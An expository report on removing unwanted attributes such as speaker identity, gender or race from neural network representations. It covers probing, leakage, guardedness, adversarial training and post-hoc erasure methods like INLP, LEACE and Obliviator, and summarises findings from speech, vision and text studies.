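# Removing unwanted information from learned representations with inputs the model generates itself

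## What it means to remove information from a representation

A neural network computes its output in layers, and each layer passes a list of numbers to the next. The numbers at a chosen layer form a representation of the input, and the part of the network that computes them is the encoder. The rest of the network, or a separate program, then works from the representation. An engineer can therefore take an encoder that someone else trained on a large amount of data and build a small system on top of it. Any information the representation keeps from the input, useful or not, is available to every system built on it.

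A recording of somebody reading a sentence aloud holds the words and the voice in the same sound wave. A speech encoder cuts the recording into short frames and computes a vector (a list of numbers) for each. *ContentVec* (Qian, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) writes this as R = f(X), where X = [X₁, …, X_T] is the recording in T frames, f is the encoder and R = [R₁, …, R_T] is the representation. For a system that transcribes speech, R should keep as much information about the words as possible and be the same whoever is speaking. Encoders do not do this by default. HuBERT, a widely used speech encoder trained on recordings without transcripts, captures the words well, but *ContentVec* cites a speaker identification accuracy of up to 81.4% from its representations on a standard benchmark. Without transcripts, nothing marks which variation in the sound belongs to the speaker and which to the words,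 so removing the voice can also remove information about the words, which for most uses is worse than leaving a trace of the voice.

The speaker's identity is the unwanted attribute in this example. In a hiring system it might be gender or race. Whether an attribute is unwanted always depends on the use. Parraga, More and colleagues (2022) point out in *Debiasing Methods for Fairer Neural Models in Vision and Language Research* that ethnicity may need protection in some applications but matters in medical diagnosis because of genetic predisposition. Similarly, a bank that verifies callers by voice needs the speaker's identity, which a transcriber would discard. Leaving the attribute out of the input is seldom enough to remove it, because a postcode can stand in for ethnicity, and a recording of someone's words also contains their voice.

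### Probes, leakage and guardedness

Inspecting R doesn't show whether it still contains the voice, so researchers usually test for it with a probe. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) describes a procedure in which the experimenter runs a trained model on a set of inputs, collects the representations, and trains a separate classifier to predict some property from them, keeping the model frozen. *Similarity Analysis of Self-Supervised Speech Representations* (2020) uses two linear probes. One predicts the speech sound in each frame, and the other predicts the speaker from the average over all frames. If a representation kept only the words, the first probe would do well and the second would do no better than chance.

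Leakage is how well the unwanted attribute can be predicted from a representation or an output. Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, count an attribute as leaked if a classifier can predict it from the representation more accurately than chance, and as guarded if nobody can train such a classifier. They trained an encoder to judge whether tweets were positive or negative in mood, using data designed so that race was unrelated to mood and therefore no help with the task. A classifier trained afterwards on the encoder's output still predicted the tweet author's race with 64.5% accuracy, where chance was 50%. The race labels were estimated from the author's location and vocabulary.

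The trouble with "nobody can train such a classifier" is that nobody can try them all. Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell (2022), in *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications*, therefore define guardedness relative to a stated family of classifiers, V. Writing Z for the attribute, they measure

I_V(R → Z) = H_V(Z) − H_V(Z | R).

H_V(Z) is the lowest average log loss (a penalty that grows as a classifier gives less probability to the true answer) that a classifier in V can reach without using the representation. H_V(Z | R) is the lowest it can reach when it uses the representation. If the difference between the two is less than a small ε, the representation is guarded against V. For example, with two equally frequent speakers, the lowest average loss without R is 1 bit per recording. If the best linear classifier still has a loss of 1 bit when it uses R, then R is guarded against linear classifiers,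 but not necessarily against other kinds.

An attribute that linear classifiers cannot predict better than a blind guess, as measured by log loss, may still be fully predictable by a nonlinear classifier. Suppose the representations fall into four equal clusters, one in each quadrant of a plane, with speaker A at top right and bottom left and speaker B at top left and bottom right. Both speakers' points average out at the centre, and no linear classifier gets a lower log loss than the blind guess. A classifier that multiplies the two coordinates separates the speakers perfectly, because the product is positive for A and negative for B. The choice of score also matters, since a straight line that cuts off one corner classifies three in four recordings correctly, although its log loss is no better than that of the blind guess. Ravfogel and colleagues use a four-cluster example to show how a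 later classifier that sorts points by quadrant can recover a guarded attribute. Concept erasure methods change a representation so that a chosen attribute is no longer predictable while the rest survives, but Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, report that existing methods remain vulnerable to nonlinear classifiers in practice.

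Researchers disagree about which probe to use, and Belinkov reviews both positions. Some prefer simple probes, because a complex one can memorise its training examples and score well on a representation that holds little information. One check is to train the probe on randomly assigned labels and see how well it does. Nonlinear probes often do well on these too, which casts doubt on their other scores. Others argue that the best estimate of what a representation contains requires the strongest probe available. For a claim of removal, the second position seems right, since an outsider who wants to identify a speaker can use a strong classifier, though the check with random labels is still worth running.

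A low score can also mislead. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (2026) describes an auditor who uses a linear probe to look for gender information in a language model. On a realistic body of text, in which about seven in ten sentences mention no demographic attribute, the probe reaches an AUC of 0.70 (the probability that it ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance). When only the test data is changed, to a sample of a hundred sentences with fewer gender markers, the AUC is 0.55, which is statistically indistinguishable from chance.

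Whether information seems to be absent also depends on which layer one examines. Chiu, Fung and colleagues (2025), in *A Large-Scale Probing Analysis of Speaker-Specific Attributes in Self-Supervised Speech Representations*, probed eleven speech models layer by layer and found that in the larger models, speaker information reappears in the deep layers, which many researchers had thought held only linguistic content.

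### Erasing and ignoring

What a probe can recover from R is different from what a system does with R, though much of the debiasing literature conflates the two. Erasing an attribute means removing it from the representation, while ignoring it means leaving it there and training the later parts of the system not to use it.

*SelfVC* (Neekhara, Hussain and colleagues, 2024) gives a clear example of ignoring information without removing it. It describes a system for voice conversion, which re-speaks a recording in another person's voice. During the main training, the encoder for the words stays frozen and only the synthesiser, which produces the new audio, learns. The synthesiser receives a separate vector that describes the desired voice and learns to take the voice from there. A listener may hear nothing of the original speaker in the result, but the encoder's representation holds exactly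 as much information about that speaker as before, because training did not change the encoder.

Torres, Roebel and Obin (2026), in *A Comprehensive Study of Content Representations for Speech Synthesis*, treat this as a flaw in the usual way of testing speech representations. If the generator has its own channel for identity, good voice conversion is weak evidence about what R contains. They trained generators that receive only R, so any trace of the original speaker in the generated audio must have come through R. They then tested whether an automatic speaker verifier could match the generated audio to real recordings of the same person. The score is the equal error rate, which is the error rate at the setting where false matches and false rejections are equally common. A score of 50% means the verifier does no better than chance.

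HuBERT's representation gave 1.3%, so the original voice came through almost intact. The encoder that Qian and colleagues built to be independent of the speaker gave 16.3%, which is better but still far from 50%, and a classifier could still tell the speaker's gender from the generated audio 91% of the time. Torres and colleagues also trained a small speech recogniser to output written characters. Training on text alone did not remove the voice from the recogniser's continuous features, which gave 8.6%. The figure rose to 46.6%, with gender at chance, only when the recogniser had to represent each frame with one of 256 codes. These codes also preserved the words less accurately than HuBERT did. Transcripts of the generated speech differed from transcripts of the original by 2.7%, against 0.5% for HuBERT. The method gives a lower bound on what R contains, since a better generator might bring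 out more, though a generator three times the size changed little.

The same split appears in text. *How Gender Debiasing Affects Internal Model Representations, and Why It Matters* (2022) compares measures of biased output with a measure of how easily gender can be extracted from inside the model. Some debiasing reduces biased output without making gender harder to extract, and the paper concludes that such a model remains biased. That may be too strong as a general rule, since a model can hold information without using it. A successful probe shows that a representation correlates with an attribute but, as Belinkov stresses, does not show that the model's predictions depend on that attribute.

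*LEACE* (2023), which presents a method of linear erasure, starts from the observation that a model can use a concept only if its hidden states carry information about it. Erasing an attribute against a broad enough family of classifiers therefore prevents the later parts of the model from using it. However, showing that the later parts do not use the attribute does not establish whether the hidden states still carry information about it.

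Whether an attribute must be removed from R or merely ignored depends on who can access R. Ignoring it may be enough if a company keeps R inside its own product and releases only the output, but not if it releases R as anonymised data. *What Do Sound Event Embeddings Reveal?* (2026) treats the probe as an attack by someone with this kind of access, who has frozen audio representations and some labelled speech from each of several speakers and trains a simple classifier to identify the speaker. Retraining is also a risk. The later layers learn to ignore the attribute, so an engineer who replaces them with new ones gets it back along with everything else in R.

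Editing a representation may not remove information from it. *Bias Is a Subspace, Not a Coordinate* (2025) tests a method called SFID, which replaces the numbers in an image representation that are most closely tied to an attribute such as race, gender or age. After SFID replaced 100 of the 512 numbers, the accuracy of a linear probe fell by less than 1%, because the information was spread over many more numbers than those 100.

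### Where the altered inputs come from

One way to make a network discard or ignore an attribute is to alter it in the training inputs while keeping the target outputs the same. If the pitch of a recording changes at random but the correct transcript does not, pitch becomes a poor predictor of the transcript. A perfect alteration would produce a counterfactual, such as the same sentence spoken with the same timing and expression in a different voice, but real alterations fall short of this.

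The word "adversarial" has two meanings in this literature. An adversarial classifier is a second network that trains alongside the encoder. In the speech example, the classifier is trained to identify the speaker from R, while the encoder is trained to produce an R that makes the classifier fail. The recordings are not altered. An adversarial example is an altered input or hidden state. A search procedure, which doesn't require a second network, adjusts a recording, usually within a small limit, to cause the largest error it can find in a particular model.

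Altered inputs come from four main sources. The designer must also choose the training target, which is the answer the network should give for an altered input.

| Source of the altered input | In the speech example | Does it change as the model learns? | Example of a training target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule | Scale pitch and vocal resonances by random factors | No | The original recording (real data), or labels computed by other models (model output) |
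| Another model | Have a finished voice converter re-speak the sentence | No | A human transcript (real data) |
| Generation by the current model | Have the network under training re-speak the sentence, then train it on the result | Yes | The original recording (real data) |
| Search on the current model | Adjust the recording until the current model's error is as large as the limit allows | Yes | A human transcript (real data) |

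"Self-generated input" covers both inputs the current model generates and inputs found by searching on it, since both depend on the network's state at that point in training. The training target is chosen separately, and it can lead the encoder to keep information that the inputs were meant to help remove. Qian and colleagues alter their inputs by a fixed rule, but they use other models to compute the target labels from copies of the recordings that a voice converter has changed into a single voice. The converter sometimes damages the words, and some trace of the original speaker survives in the labels. Training an encoder to predict those labels encourages it to keep that trace, so they give the predictor speaker information separately. Using a real recording as the target avoids the converter's mistakes, but the recording contains the speaker's full voice, so the network needs a source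 of information about that voice.

This report's question is whether the source of the altered inputs changes what a model stops encoding, or stops using. Neekhara and colleagues expected that it would. They argue that pitch and resonance shifts cover only some of the differences between real voices, while a voice converter in training produces more varied alterations, and harder ones as it improves. The opposing concern is that a model can vary only what it has already learned to vary, and that its output may contain regularities that no real recording has. A fair test would change only the source of the inputs, keeping the network, training time and target fixed, and would measure both the system's behaviour and the representation. Neekhara and colleagues' comparison between fixed rules and self-generated inputs keeps the architecture and the number of training epochs the same, but because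 the encoder is frozen, it can show only what the synthesiser uses.

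## Training the encoder against a classifier for the unwanted attribute

One way to make a network discard an attribute is to penalise the encoder whenever an adversarial classifier can predict that attribute from the representation R. This is more direct than altering the training inputs, which it leaves unchanged.

### The objective and one update

The method comes from domain adaptation, in which a system learns from labelled data of one kind (say, book reviews) and must then work on unlabelled data of another kind (say, reviews of kitchen appliances). *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation* (Ganin and Lempitsky, 2014) introduced the method, and *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* (Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues, 2015) gave a longer account. The attribute they removed was the kind of data an example came from. Their argument for removing it rests on a theorem that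 bounds the error on the new data by the sum of the error on the old data, a term for how well a classifier can tell the two kinds apart, and some further terms. If R doesn't reveal where an example came from, a predictor that works on book reviews has a better chance of working on appliance reviews.

The same objective applies to any labelled attribute. Call the loss on the main task L_task and the adversarial classifier's loss on the attribute L_attr. Training then pursues two goals at once:

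- the classifier minimises L_attr;
- the encoder and the task predictor minimise L_task − λ L_attr.

The designer chooses the weight λ, which sets how much task accuracy the encoder may give up to make the classifier less accurate.

1. The encoder computes R from a recording. The predictor guesses the transcript from R and the classifier guesses the speaker. Comparing both guesses with the right answers gives L_task and L_attr.
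2. The classifier adjusts its weights to recognise the speaker better: θ_a ← θ_a − μ ∂L_attr/∂θ_a, where μ is the step size.
3. The predictor adjusts its weights to transcribe better: θ_c ← θ_c − μ ∂L_task/∂θ_c.
4. The encoder adjusts its weights to help the predictor and hinder the classifier: θ_f ← θ_f − μ (∂L_task/∂θ_f − λ ∂L_attr/∂θ_f).

Suppose one of the numbers in R reflects both a word and a voice, and raising it slightly would reduce the task loss at a rate of 0.3 and the classifier's loss at a rate of 0.5. With λ = 1, the slope of the combined loss is −0.3 + 0.5 = 0.2, so the update lowers the number and loses some information about the word. With λ = 0.5, the slope is −0.3 + 0.25 = −0.05, so the update raises the number and keeps the information about the voice.

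Ordinary training software would send the classifier's gradient (the list of these slopes) back to the encoder with its sign unchanged, which would make the speaker easier to recognise. To prevent this, Ganin and Lempitsky placed a gradient reversal layer between the encoder and the classifier. The layer passes R forward unchanged and multiplies the gradient by −λ on the way back. It has no weights, and it allows a single backward pass to carry out all three adjustments.

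This objective is closely related to guardedness. If the classifier were always the best one in its family V, its loss would equal H_V(Z | R). Since H_V(Z) doesn't depend on R, raising that loss would then be the same as lowering I_V(R → Z). So the method should work if V is broad enough and the classifier is optimal at every step. In practice, the classifier isn't optimal at every step, because it takes only a small step per update while the encoder keeps changing.

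Training can also become unstable. *Domain-adversarial training of multi-speaker TTS* (2020) applies the method to speech synthesis and warns that a single unusual recording can produce a very large gradient from the classifier. It describes capping the gradient as a remedy.

### Balanced data and a gender critic

When an unwanted attribute is correlated with the right answer in the training data, it seems simpler to collect data without that correlation. In *Balanced Datasets Are Not Enough*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2018) tested this with gender as the unwanted attribute. They used photographs of people from two public collections, training models to name the objects in COCO and the actions in imSitu.

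They measured leakage with a classifier, which they call an attacker, that predicts the gender of the person in the photograph. Chance is 50%, because they trained and tested it on equal numbers of men and women. Dataset leakage is the attacker's accuracy when given only the correct object labels. For COCO it was 67.7%, since some objects appear more often with one gender. Model leakage is the attacker's accuracy when given the outputs of a trained model, and it was 70.5%.

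The two figures are not directly comparable, because the model makes mistakes and random mistakes would weaken the link with gender. So Wang and colleagues flipped correct labels at random until they were as inaccurate as the model's predictions. The attacker's accuracy on those labels was 60.5%. They call the remaining gap of 9.9 points bias amplification, meaning the leakage beyond what a model with only random errors would show. The table gives their main COCO results. F1 measures accuracy on the task, and the other columns are percentages or percentage points.

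| Condition | Gender from model outputs | Gender from equally inaccurate labels | Amplification | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 70.46 | 60.53 | 9.93 | 53.75 |
| Balanced data | 63.22 | 52.85 | 10.37 | 42.89 |
| Faces blacked out | 69.53 | 60.24 | 9.29 | 51.81 |
| Whole people blacked out | 65.72 | 59.76 | 5.96 | 48.72 |
| Adversarial mask on the image | 68.49 | 60.47 | 8.02 | 52.82 |
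| Adversarial classifier on the last convolutional layer | 64.92 | 60.35 | 4.57 | 52.54 |
| Balanced data and adversarial classifier | 54.91 | 52.40 | 2.51 | 38.98 |

Balancing meant discarding photographs until each object appeared about equally often with men and women, which cut the set from 22,826 to 6,156. Leakage from the correct labels fell to 53.2%, close to chance, but amplification didn't fall, and on imSitu it rose from 20.5 points to 21.6. Wang and colleagues suggest that unlabelled features are the cause. Even if a collection shows as many men cooking as women, children may appear often in cooking scenes and more often with women than with men. A model can then learn to associate children with cooking and so predict cooking more often for women. They did not test this explanation directly, but it fits the results, and balancing on known labels would not address the problem it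 describes.

The adversarial classifier did much better. Applied to the last convolutional layer, it cut amplification by a little over half on COCO and by about two thirds on imSitu, while F1 fell by 1.2 and 2.3 points, respectively. The paper at one point describes this as a cut in model leakage, which overstates it. Leakage from the COCO model's outputs fell only from 70.5% to 64.9%, and much of the remaining leakage was already present in the correct labels. The attacker worked from the model's outputs, so these figures measure what the predictions reveal about gender, not how much gender information remained in the representation.

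The study also compares fixed and learned alterations of the image. For the learned version, a network was trained to mask each photograph in a way that obscured gender but kept the objects recognisable. On COCO, the learned mask reduced amplification more than blacking out faces did, and lowered accuracy less. Blacking out whole people reduced amplification further but lowered F1 by five points. Neither worked as well as altering the representation.

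### What a fresh classifier recovers

Earlier in 2018, Elazar and Goldberg had trained attackers on the representation itself. They added an adversarial classifier to the tweet encoder from which an attacker had predicted race with 64.5% accuracy. The adversarial classifier's accuracy soon fell to about 50%, the level of chance, and was 49.0% after 50 passes through the data. But when they froze the encoder and trained a new classifier with the same architecture on the same data, it reached 56.0%. On tweets not used in the adversarial training, an attacker reached 59.7%. For other combinations of task and attribute, attackers reached between 57.3% and 63.1%.

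*Multiple-Attribute Text Style Transfer* (Subramanian, Lample and colleagues, 2018) reports a much larger gap. The paper is about rewriting text, for example turning a positive review into a negative one. Most systems at the time used an adversarial classifier to remove the sentiment from R, then gave the desired sentiment separately to the decoder, which writes the new text. Subramanian and colleagues trained such a system at several values of λ and compared the classifier from training with a fresh one of the same design.

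| Weight λ | Fresh classifier (test data) | Classifier trained jointly (training data) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.8% | 89.45% |
| 0.001 | 92.6% | 85.04% |
| 0.01 | 91.3% | 75.47% |
| 0.03 | 93.5% | 61.16% |
| 0.1 | 94.5% | 57.63% |
| 1.0 | 86.1% | 52.75% |
| 10 | 85.2% | 51.89% |

At λ = 1.0, the fresh classifier still recovered the sentiment 86.1% of the time, although judging by the last column alone, the sentiment would seem almost gone. The 86.1% was measured on test data, where classifiers usually do worse than on training data. At λ = 0.1, the fresh classifier did slightly better than with no adversary. A classifier that read the original reviews reached 97.7%, so even the heaviest weight removed only a modest part of the sentiment information.

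The likely reason is that the encoder was trained against a single classifier that kept changing, and each update only made that classifier worse with its current weights. Suppose the classifier separates positive from negative reviews along the horizontal axis of a plane. The encoder can lower its accuracy by making the two groups overlap horizontally and differ vertically. As the classifier gradually turns towards the vertical axis, the encoder moves the difference again. The classifier's accuracy can stay near 50% throughout, although the two groups are always separable. Once training ends, the encoder no longer changes, so a new classifier can be trained for as long as it takes to separate them.

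Both studies support this reading. The fresh classifiers had the same architecture as the ones they replaced, so greater capacity doesn't explain their success. Elazar and Goldberg also considered whether the encoder had removed the attribute only from the examples it trained on. If it had, a fresh classifier should have scored at chance on the training data, but it scored between 58.1% and 64.3%. In the first row of the table, where λ is 0 and the encoder isn't trained against the classifier, the jointly trained classifier still scores 4 points lower than the fresh one, which may be partly because the encoder was changing while the classifier learned.

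Elazar and Goldberg found that rare words were another source of leakage. The tweets whose race label attackers consistently got right contained rarer words than the tweets on which attackers disagreed. They suggest that these words appear too infrequently in training for the encoder to learn to neutralise them.

Subramanian and colleagues dropped the adversarial term and instead trained on the model's own rewrites, a technique called back-translation. They let sentiment stay in R as long as the decoder learned to override it.

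### Stronger, more numerous and better trained classifiers

The encoder may have kept the information because these classifiers were too weak. Elazar and Goldberg tried a larger classifier and several classifiers at once, either of which might have forced the encoder to remove it.

The standard classifier had a hidden layer of 300 units. Enlarging it to between 500 and 8,000 units didn't help remove race in the mood task, where the attacker's accuracy was between 56.2% and 58.1%, compared with 56.0% before. For gender, in a different task, the largest classifier reduced leakage from 58.5% to 55.4%. Raising λ had similarly uneven effects, and at λ = 5 the encoder could no longer learn the mood task.

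Using several classifiers with different random starting weights worked better. With five, leakage fell to 54.8% for race and 54.1% for gender. With ten, the model could not be trained on the main task. When Elazar and Goldberg made the data more realistic by letting race correlate with mood, larger classifiers made leakage worse, and using five classifiers instead of one reduced it only from 60.6% to 58.6%. So the reply is partly right, since adding classifiers reduced leakage, but training failed before any setting eliminated it.

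Another option when the classifier can't keep up is to train it more often. Jaiswal, Moyer and colleagues (2020), in *Invariant Representations through Adversarial Forgetting*, say that the classifier should ideally converge before every change to the encoder. That takes too much computation, so they update the classifier ten times for each update of the rest of the model. Their encoder produces a full description z of the input, from which a decoder must be able to reconstruct the original. A separate network produces a mask m of numbers between 0 and 1, and the final representation is z multiplied by m, element by element. The adversarial gradient reaches only the mask network. They also replace gradient reversal with random attribute labels as the target, which pushes the classifier towards chance. If it were pushed into being consistently wrong instead, it would still reveal the attribute,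 because its answers could be inverted.

On pictures of chairs seen from four directions, a two-layer classifier trained afterwards predicted the direction with 25% accuracy under the new method, which is chance, and 69% under an earlier method that the paper treats as equivalent to gradient reversal. The new method also gave better accuracy on the type of chair, at 84% against 68%. Accuracy on the unwanted attribute was also at chance for faces under different lighting and for rotated digits.

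These are the best results for adversarial training in this group of studies, but they were measured with only one small probe, about the same size as the adversary. The mask may also leave information in place, because multiplying a number by 0.01 makes it smaller without destroying what it encodes. Jaiswal and colleagues acknowledge that in exact arithmetic only a mask value of zero removes information, but they argue that rounding errors remove what remains in practice. Rescaling the representation before attacking it would be a good test of that claim.

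*Deep Concept Removal* (Klochkov, Ton and colleagues, 2023) places linear classifiers at several layers. The method uses a separate set of examples with and without the attribute, such as images with and without stripes, so the training data doesn't need attribute labels. At each chosen layer, they fit a linear classifier to this set and penalise the squared length of its weight vector, on the reasoning that if no direction in R predicts the attribute, the best weights are all zero. The encoder's gradient accounts for how the fitted classifier would change as the encoder changes, so the encoder is trained against approximately the best linear classifier for the current representation.

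Accuracy depended on which layers had classifiers. In one experiment, the training digits had stripes whose angle revealed the correct label, and the test digits had no stripes. One network reached 84% accuracy with a classifier only at the last hidden layer, and about 98% when Klochkov and colleagues added another at its widest middle layer. As a rule, they place classifiers just before the network narrows, because they suspect that narrowing mixes the attribute with useful features.

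Results on harder tests were mixed. In classifying hair colour in celebrity photographs, where gender was the misleading cue, accuracy on the lowest-scoring group rose from 79.7% with ordinary training to 83.9%. In telling waterbirds from landbirds, where the background was the misleading cue, it fell from 85.5% to 68.2%. These scores measure whether a model still relies on the cue. In a separate test on pictures of professors and schoolteachers, a linear classifier on the last layer predicted gender no better than chance, but a nonlinear one might have done better.

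### Adversarial removal in 2025 and 2026

*Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) lists gradient reversal, a form of adversarial training, among several nonlinear approaches and calls nonlinear erasure "largely an open problem". *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) says that nonlinear methods as a group remove more in practice than linear methods do, but lack formal guarantees and often damage information the task needs.

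Gradient reversal is also often harder to apply now than it was in 2018, because it has to adjust the encoder's weights. Elazar and Goldberg trained their own encoder, a single-layer recurrent network, but engineers now often start from a large model that someone else trained. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* notes that limited computing power or lack of access to the model's parameters often rules out training the whole system. Much current work, including the method Akbari and colleagues propose, therefore edits representations after the encoder has finished training.

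The 2018 leakage figures come from small networks, so they are a poor guide to how much a modern adversarially trained encoder would leak. But Elazar and Goldberg's advice about testing applies to networks of any size. A separate classifier, trained after the encoder is frozen and preferably tested on new data, has to confirm that the attribute was removed, because the accuracy of the classifier used in training is not evidence of removal.

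## Erasing an attribute from representations already learned

Post-hoc erasure edits an encoder's representations without retraining the encoder. An engineer runs the frozen encoder on a collection of inputs, pairs each representation R with a label for its attribute Z, and uses those pairs to fit a function that edits R to remove Z. Later systems receive only the edited representation R′. This method requires no new inputs and no access to the encoder's weights. However, the encoder is unchanged, so anyone who can run it on the original recordings still gets R, including its information about the speaker's voice.

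Hiding Z alone is easy, since replacing every representation with the same list of zeros does it. The difficulty is preserving as much useful information, or utility, as possible at a given level of erasure.

### Linear erasure

Shauli Ravfogel and colleagues introduced iterative nullspace projection (INLP) in 2020. Akbari and colleagues describe it as repeatedly projecting the representations onto the nullspace of a linear classifier, the set of vectors that the classifier's weights map to zero.

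1. Train a linear classifier to predict the attribute from R. Call its weight vector w.
2. Subtract from every representation its component along w: R ← R − w(w·R)/‖w‖². The classifier now gives every input the same score.
3. Train a new classifier on what remains, and repeat until no linear classifier beats a blind guess.

One round is often not enough, because the first classifier may not use every difference between the groups. Suppose speaker A's representations average (1, 1) and speaker B's average (−1, −1), and the vertical coordinate is much noisier than the horizontal one. The classifier will rely mostly on the horizontal coordinate, so the first round removes a nearly horizontal direction. The averages still differ along the remaining direction, so a second round removes that too. The two rounds together erase the whole two-dimensional representation, although the averages differed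 only along one diagonal line.

Nora Belrose and colleagues avoid the repetition in *LEACE* (least-squares concept erasure). They proved that a representation is guarded against linear classifiers exactly when the average representation is the same for every value of the attribute. This holds for all convex losses, including log loss.

Equal averages are enough because a linear classifier's average score over a group equals its score at the group's average point. With a convex loss, the average loss over the group is at least the loss at that point, so if all the groups share one average point, the classifier can't do better than a constant answer. If the averages differ, a linear classifier can achieve a lower log loss than the best constant answer by giving a small weight to the direction of the difference.

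Equal averages are the same thing as zero covariance between the representation and the attribute, because

Cov(R_i, Z_j) = P(Z = j) · (E[R_i | Z = j] − E[R_i]).

Here R_i is the i-th number in the representation, and Z_j is 1 when the attribute has value j and 0 otherwise. Write Σ_RZ for the matrix of all these covariances. A map of the form R′ = PR + b then guards the attribute against linear classifiers if and only if PΣ_RZ = 0. Many matrices P satisfy this, including the one that sets everything to zero. LEACE is the one that minimises the average squared distance between R and R′:

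R′ = R − W⁺ΠW(R − E[R]).

The matrix W whitens the data, rescaling them so that every direction has variance 1 and no two coordinates correlate. Π is the orthogonal projection onto the directions spanned by WΣ_RZ, and W⁺ undoes the whitening. So the formula centres and whitens the representation, picks out the part that covaries with the attribute, converts that part back to the original coordinates and subtracts it.

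A small example shows why whitening makes the change smaller. Take two equally frequent speakers whose averages are (1, 0) and (−1, 0), and suppose each coordinate has variance 2 and their covariance is 1. Setting the first coordinate to zero removes the difference between the speakers' averages, with an average squared change of 2. LEACE replaces the first coordinate with the best linear guess from the second, giving R′ = (R₂/2, R₂). The second coordinate has the same average for both speakers, so the guess does too, and the average squared change is 1.5. After whitening, no coordinate helps predict another, so an orthogonal projection is the best choice in that space. Belrose and colleagues proved that the same map is optimal for every squared distance that comes from an inner product, so it doesn't depend on how the engineer weights the coordinates. For an attribute with two values, LEACE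 removes a single direction.

### Four points that linear erasure does not change

Linear erasure fails on the four-cluster pattern from the first section. Shrink each cluster to a single point, so that (1, 1) and (−1, −1) have attribute 0, (1, −1) and (−1, 1) have attribute 1, and all four are equally frequent. Both groups average (0, 0), so Σ_RZ and Π are zero and the LEACE formula returns R′ = R. INLP makes no change either, since the linear classifier with the lowest log loss has weights of zero. Yet the product of the coordinates still differs between the groups, and the formula

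Z = (1 − R₁R₂)/2

gives the attribute exactly.

Belrose and colleagues suggest that linear erasure might still be enough for neural networks, because interpretability research has found that networks often encode features linearly. They also propose concept scrubbing, which applies LEACE at every layer in turn. If a later layer multiplied the two coordinates, the product would appear in that layer's representation, with an average of 1 for one group and −1 for the other, and LEACE would remove it there. This could stop a model from using the attribute in its own output, but it would not stop an outsider who has R′ from recovering the attribute by multiplying the coordinates.

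A linear map can erase the attribute completely in this example. Dropping the vertical coordinate leaves only the values 1 and −1, and each occurs equally often with both attribute values. LEACE doesn't find this projection because it compares only the averages for the two attribute values, which are already equal, so it removes nothing.

### Matching whole distributions

Antoine Saillenfest and Pirmin Lemberger search for such a projection in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, which appeared in July 2025. Their method, LEOPARD, compares the full distributions of the two groups after projection with a score called maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). It starts from a similarity between two points, k(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖²/2σ²), which is 1 for identical points and falls towards 0 as they move apart. If a and a′ are points from one group and b and b′ are points from the other, then

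MMD² = average k(a, a′) + average k(b, b′) − 2 · average k(a, b).

With this similarity, the score is zero only if the two distributions are identical. For the four points above, with σ = 1, the score is about 0.75 before projection onto the horizontal axis and 0 after.

1. Choose r, the number of dimensions to keep.
2. Write the projection as P = UUᵀ, where U has r columns, and adjust U by gradient descent to lower MMD² plus a penalty that keeps the columns perpendicular and of length 1.
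3. Replace UUᵀ with the nearest exact projection.

A projection that drops dimensions is irreversible. Saillenfest and Lemberger argue that two earlier nonlinear methods, FaRM and KRaM, lack this guarantee. Both train a network to disperse the representations within each group, but the network can compute an invertible function that nearly loses information without actually losing any.

In practice, density matching did not handle strong linear differences between groups well. A cascaded version therefore applies a form of LEACE first, then matches distributions in the remaining dimensions. On GloVe word vectors, a classifier's accuracy at telling male-associated from female-associated words fell from 100% to 51.8% with 125 dimensions kept. Similarity scores between the edited vectors still correlated with human judgements at 0.64, compared with 0.70 before erasure, 0.57 for FaRM and 0.58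 for KRaM.

The main test for these methods is Bias in Bios, a collection of about 400,000 short biographies from the web, labeled with gender and one of 28 occupations. Classifiers using representations from BERT, a widely used language encoder, predicted gender with 99.4% accuracy and occupation with 80.0%. Always guessing the most common label would give 53.5% and 33.5%. Keeping 150 dimensions reduced gender accuracy to 55.9% and occupation accuracy to 65.5%. Keeping only 50 reduced both to 54.1%, so lowering gender accuracy by about two more points also lowered occupation accuracy by about eleven. With KRaM, gender accuracy was 56.4% and occupation accuracy was 51.4%.

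A second measure, minimum description length, was less favourable to the cascade. It counts the bits needed to transmit the attribute labels with a probe's help, so it reflects how hard the attribute is to extract as well as the probe's final accuracy. Gender was harder to extract after FaRM (237 kilobits) than after the cascade (about 193).

The method also did worse on DIAL, a set of tweets labeled for mood and for dialect, which stands in for race. With 15 dimensions kept, race accuracy was 57.2% and mood accuracy 70.2%. FaRM did better on both, at 53.7% and 73.9%. Saillenfest and Lemberger attribute this to the limits of a linear projection. If an attribute is spread nonlinearly over many coordinates, a projection has to discard all of them, along with any other information they contain.

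### Erasing gradually

Obliviator, which Akbari and colleagues presented in March 2026, allows the erasing function to be nonlinear. Some earlier methods mapped R into a space of nonlinear features and did linear erasure there. That protects against linear classifiers in the chosen space, but another nonlinear function may recover the attribute from the result. Akbari and colleagues therefore require R′ to be independent of the attribute, so that no function can recover it.

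They measure dependence with the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC). It sums up how strongly smooth functions of R′ can covary with functions of Z, and with suitable kernels it is zero exactly when the two are independent. For n examples, the estimate is

HSIC = (1/n²) · trace(KHLH),

where K contains the similarity of every pair of representations, L contains the similarity of every pair of attribute labels, and H subtracts averages. If representations of the same speaker tend to be more alike than those of different speakers, K and L share a pattern and the estimate is large.

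Obliviator works in rounds, each with two steps.

1. Train a small network to produce an R′ with low HSIC with the attribute and high HSIC with the original representation, with the input to the current round and, if labels exist, with the main task. The designer weights these terms.
2. Find smooth functions of the network's output that covary strongly with the same things but have zero covariance with functions of the attribute. Their values become the input to the next round.

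The second step makes useful information more prominent before the next network trains. Without it, the network tends to discard weak but useful patterns, because HSIC adds all patterns into one number and the weak ones contribute little.

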